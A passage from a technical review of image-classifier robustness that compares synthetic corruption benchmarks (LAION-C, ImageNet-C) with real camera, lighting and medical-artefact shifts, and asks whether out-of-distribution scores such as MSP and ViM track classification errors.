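- Geometric shapes and stickers cover parts of the object.
- A luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five intensities and has 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". Its Fréchet distance from LAION, computed on CLIP features, was about 70, while ImageNet-C's was about 40. The 58 networks in the study were also much less accurate on LAION-C. Lower accuracy is weak evidence that LAION-C is less like LAION, since a picture can be hard to classify because a sticker hides the object, but the larger feature distance supports the same conclusion.

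A large vision transformer, first trained on LAION images, then took the test before and after fine-tuning on the distortions themselves.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

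The classifier was right on 99.8% of the undistorted pictures. The distorted pictures must still contain much of the information a classifier needs, so many of the mistakes before fine-tuning were avoidable. However, in a laboratory test with 19 people, the best web-trained networks matched or beat the best person on most distortions, which suggests that their robustness is more than familiarity with blur.

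Li, Klein and colleagues measured accuracy on LAION-C but no OOD scores, so it's unknown whether confidence falls with accuracy on these images. Stickers and mosaics seem the most likely to cause confident errors, because they add pictures of other things. A network might name the object on a sticker with a high MSP, and if that happened often, MSP would stop tracking error on these images.

For networks trained on web images, good results on ImageNet-C may show only that scores track error on kinds of blur the network has already seen. The broader claim that scores track error under domain shift therefore remains in doubt for these networks, at least until someone tests them on unfamiliar corruptions. The doubt is weaker for the many results from networks trained on ImageNet alone, though heavy augmentation can bring it back. Label-free estimates also become less precise on unfamiliar natural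 images, as ATC's did on new subtypes of known classes, but they still have some value.

### Real cameras, light and weather

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions carried over little or not at all to unmodified photographs from other sources. They counted a classifier as robust only if its accuracy on the shifted images was higher than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

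A more recent study of street scenes, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable. It compared how well networks that label every pixel of an image performed under the 15 main corruptions, at severity 3, with how well they performed on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night.

| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation across networks |
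|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The overall figure is high partly because better networks tend to do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. The low figure for brightness is unsurprising, since that corruption makes pictures lighter. The result for fog is more worrying, because synthetic fog was meant to imitate real fog but predicted it less well than frost did.

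Both studies test whether a network that withstands synthetic damage also withstands real damage. Even if it doesn't, a score could still track one network's errors under both. ImageNet-ES tests scores directly. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with a camera. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the sensor's sensitivity, the shutter speed and the aperture. They photographed the 1,000 test pictures at 27 manual settings under each of the two lighting conditions, for 54,000 photographs, and took another 10,000 using five automatic exposures under each condition.

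| Classifier | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure, which is designed for human viewers, than with the average manual setting. In a fine-tuning experiment, adding digital augmentations that included DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. Fine-tuning partly on real photographs from the same studio as ImageNet-ES raised accuracy on that benchmark to 55.8%.

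Baek, Park and colleagues also compared EfficientNet-B0's average OOD score with its accuracy for each of the 54 combinations of light and manual settings. MSP and ODIN followed accuracy fairly well. The newer scores ReAct, ASH and ViM followed it less closely. ViM failed in the most important cases, rating images as increasingly familiar as accuracy approached zero. This may be because almost entirely black or white photographs produce weak features, which leave only a small residual for ViM to measure. ViM was the best of the five scores on unknown classes.

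The same strengths and weaknesses appeared on ImageNet-C, so someone who chose MSP over ViM based on synthetic corruptions would have chosen correctly for this real camera.

Photographing images on a screen limits the test, because the screen's own light reduces the influence of the room's light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore photographed printed pictures under six lightings, producing a set of 192,000 images called ImageNet-ES Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes this set as a more realistic test of ambient light than the screen-based one. It is also much harder to classify. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 classified 17.6% of the photographs correctly, and the largest DINOv2 model classified 62.8% correctly.

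The same study used scores to choose the camera's settings. For each scene, the camera takes 27 photographs, and the classifier labels the one that a score rates as most familiar. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on the original, screen-based ImageNet-ES.

| Choice of photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 39.2% |
| Random manual setting | 46.6% |
| ASH | 47.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.2% |
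| ReAct | 53.2% |
| ViM | 53.4% |
| MSP | 73.8% |
| Perfect choice | 87.9% |

Because all 27 photographs show the same scene, differences between easy and hard objects can't explain MSP's success. Choosing photographs by ViM, ReAct or nearest neighbour didn't beat using the best single camera setting for all scenes, which gave 54.1%. On the printed pictures, choosing by MSP raised the same network's accuracy from 13.1% with automatic exposure to 34.6%, but a perfect choice of photographs would have given 52.6%. Baek, Han and colleagues warn that the method depends on the network's confidence and could work less well with poorly calibrated networks.

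MSP therefore still tracks classification errors under real changes of light and exposure, but the size of the effect may not carry over from synthetic corruptions. Neither study checked whether a line fitted on synthetic corruptions would predict the right error rate for these photographs. The transfer test on Office-31's cameras, where estimates from MSP were off by about 10 points, gives reason to doubt that it would. Both ImageNet-ES sets also come from one laboratory and contain no dirt, rain or fog.

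### Artefacts that detectors miss

Changes in exposure affect the whole picture, but medical photographs often contain small foreign objects, which detectors may miss for reasons unrelated to how much the objects harm classification. For example, detectors tend to find an artefact more easily if it looks like the thing the classifier examines. Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

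In one study, researchers trained skin-lesion classifiers on 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 out-of-distribution detectors on real photographs with ink or charts. They sorted these artefacts by colour, counting reddish ones as similar to the lesions and others, such as green or black ones, as dissimilar. Detectors that use hidden features had an AUROC 7.1 points lower on average for dissimilar artefacts than for similar ones. For detectors that use the network's output or its second-to-last layer, the difference was 1.5 points.

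Red and black charts might appear in different kinds of photograph, so the researchers also recoloured the charts digitally and changed nothing else. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. A further experiment altered the heart, which the classifier examines in chest X-rays. The heart normally looks bright, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 6.3% lower on average when a small added square was dark rather than bright. After training on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

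A benchmark that degrades whole pictures has little chance of revealing this problem, which again raises doubts about its coverage. A lack of realism isn't the cause, since the squares are as synthetic as anything in ImageNet-C.

These AUROCs use the shift label, and on that label the feature-based detectors often performed better despite their larger drop. The best of them reached 97% on charts in colours similar to the lesions, while no confidence-based detector exceeded 76%. To track errors, a score would have to respond most strongly to the artefacts that reduce accuracy most. Black ink lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by more than twice as much, yet both belong to the group that detectors tended to miss. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with the Mahalanobis score's AUROC, though this figure is uncertain because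 there were few colours to compare.

The result casts doubt on the claim that feature-based scores track classification error, because a more harmful artefact can produce a lower score than a milder one. It is weaker evidence about MSP, because Anthony and colleagues did not report how well MSP ranked right and wrong answers among the inked photographs. They also left out large web-trained networks, reasoning that these had probably seen the same public images or similar artefacts in training.

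Two remedies had mixed success. Random colour changes during training narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others, and strong changes lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours worked more consistently for feature-based scores. The researchers found those directions using colour charts, and removing them also helped with ink, but an operator would still need examples of some artefact in several colours before a new artefact appeared.
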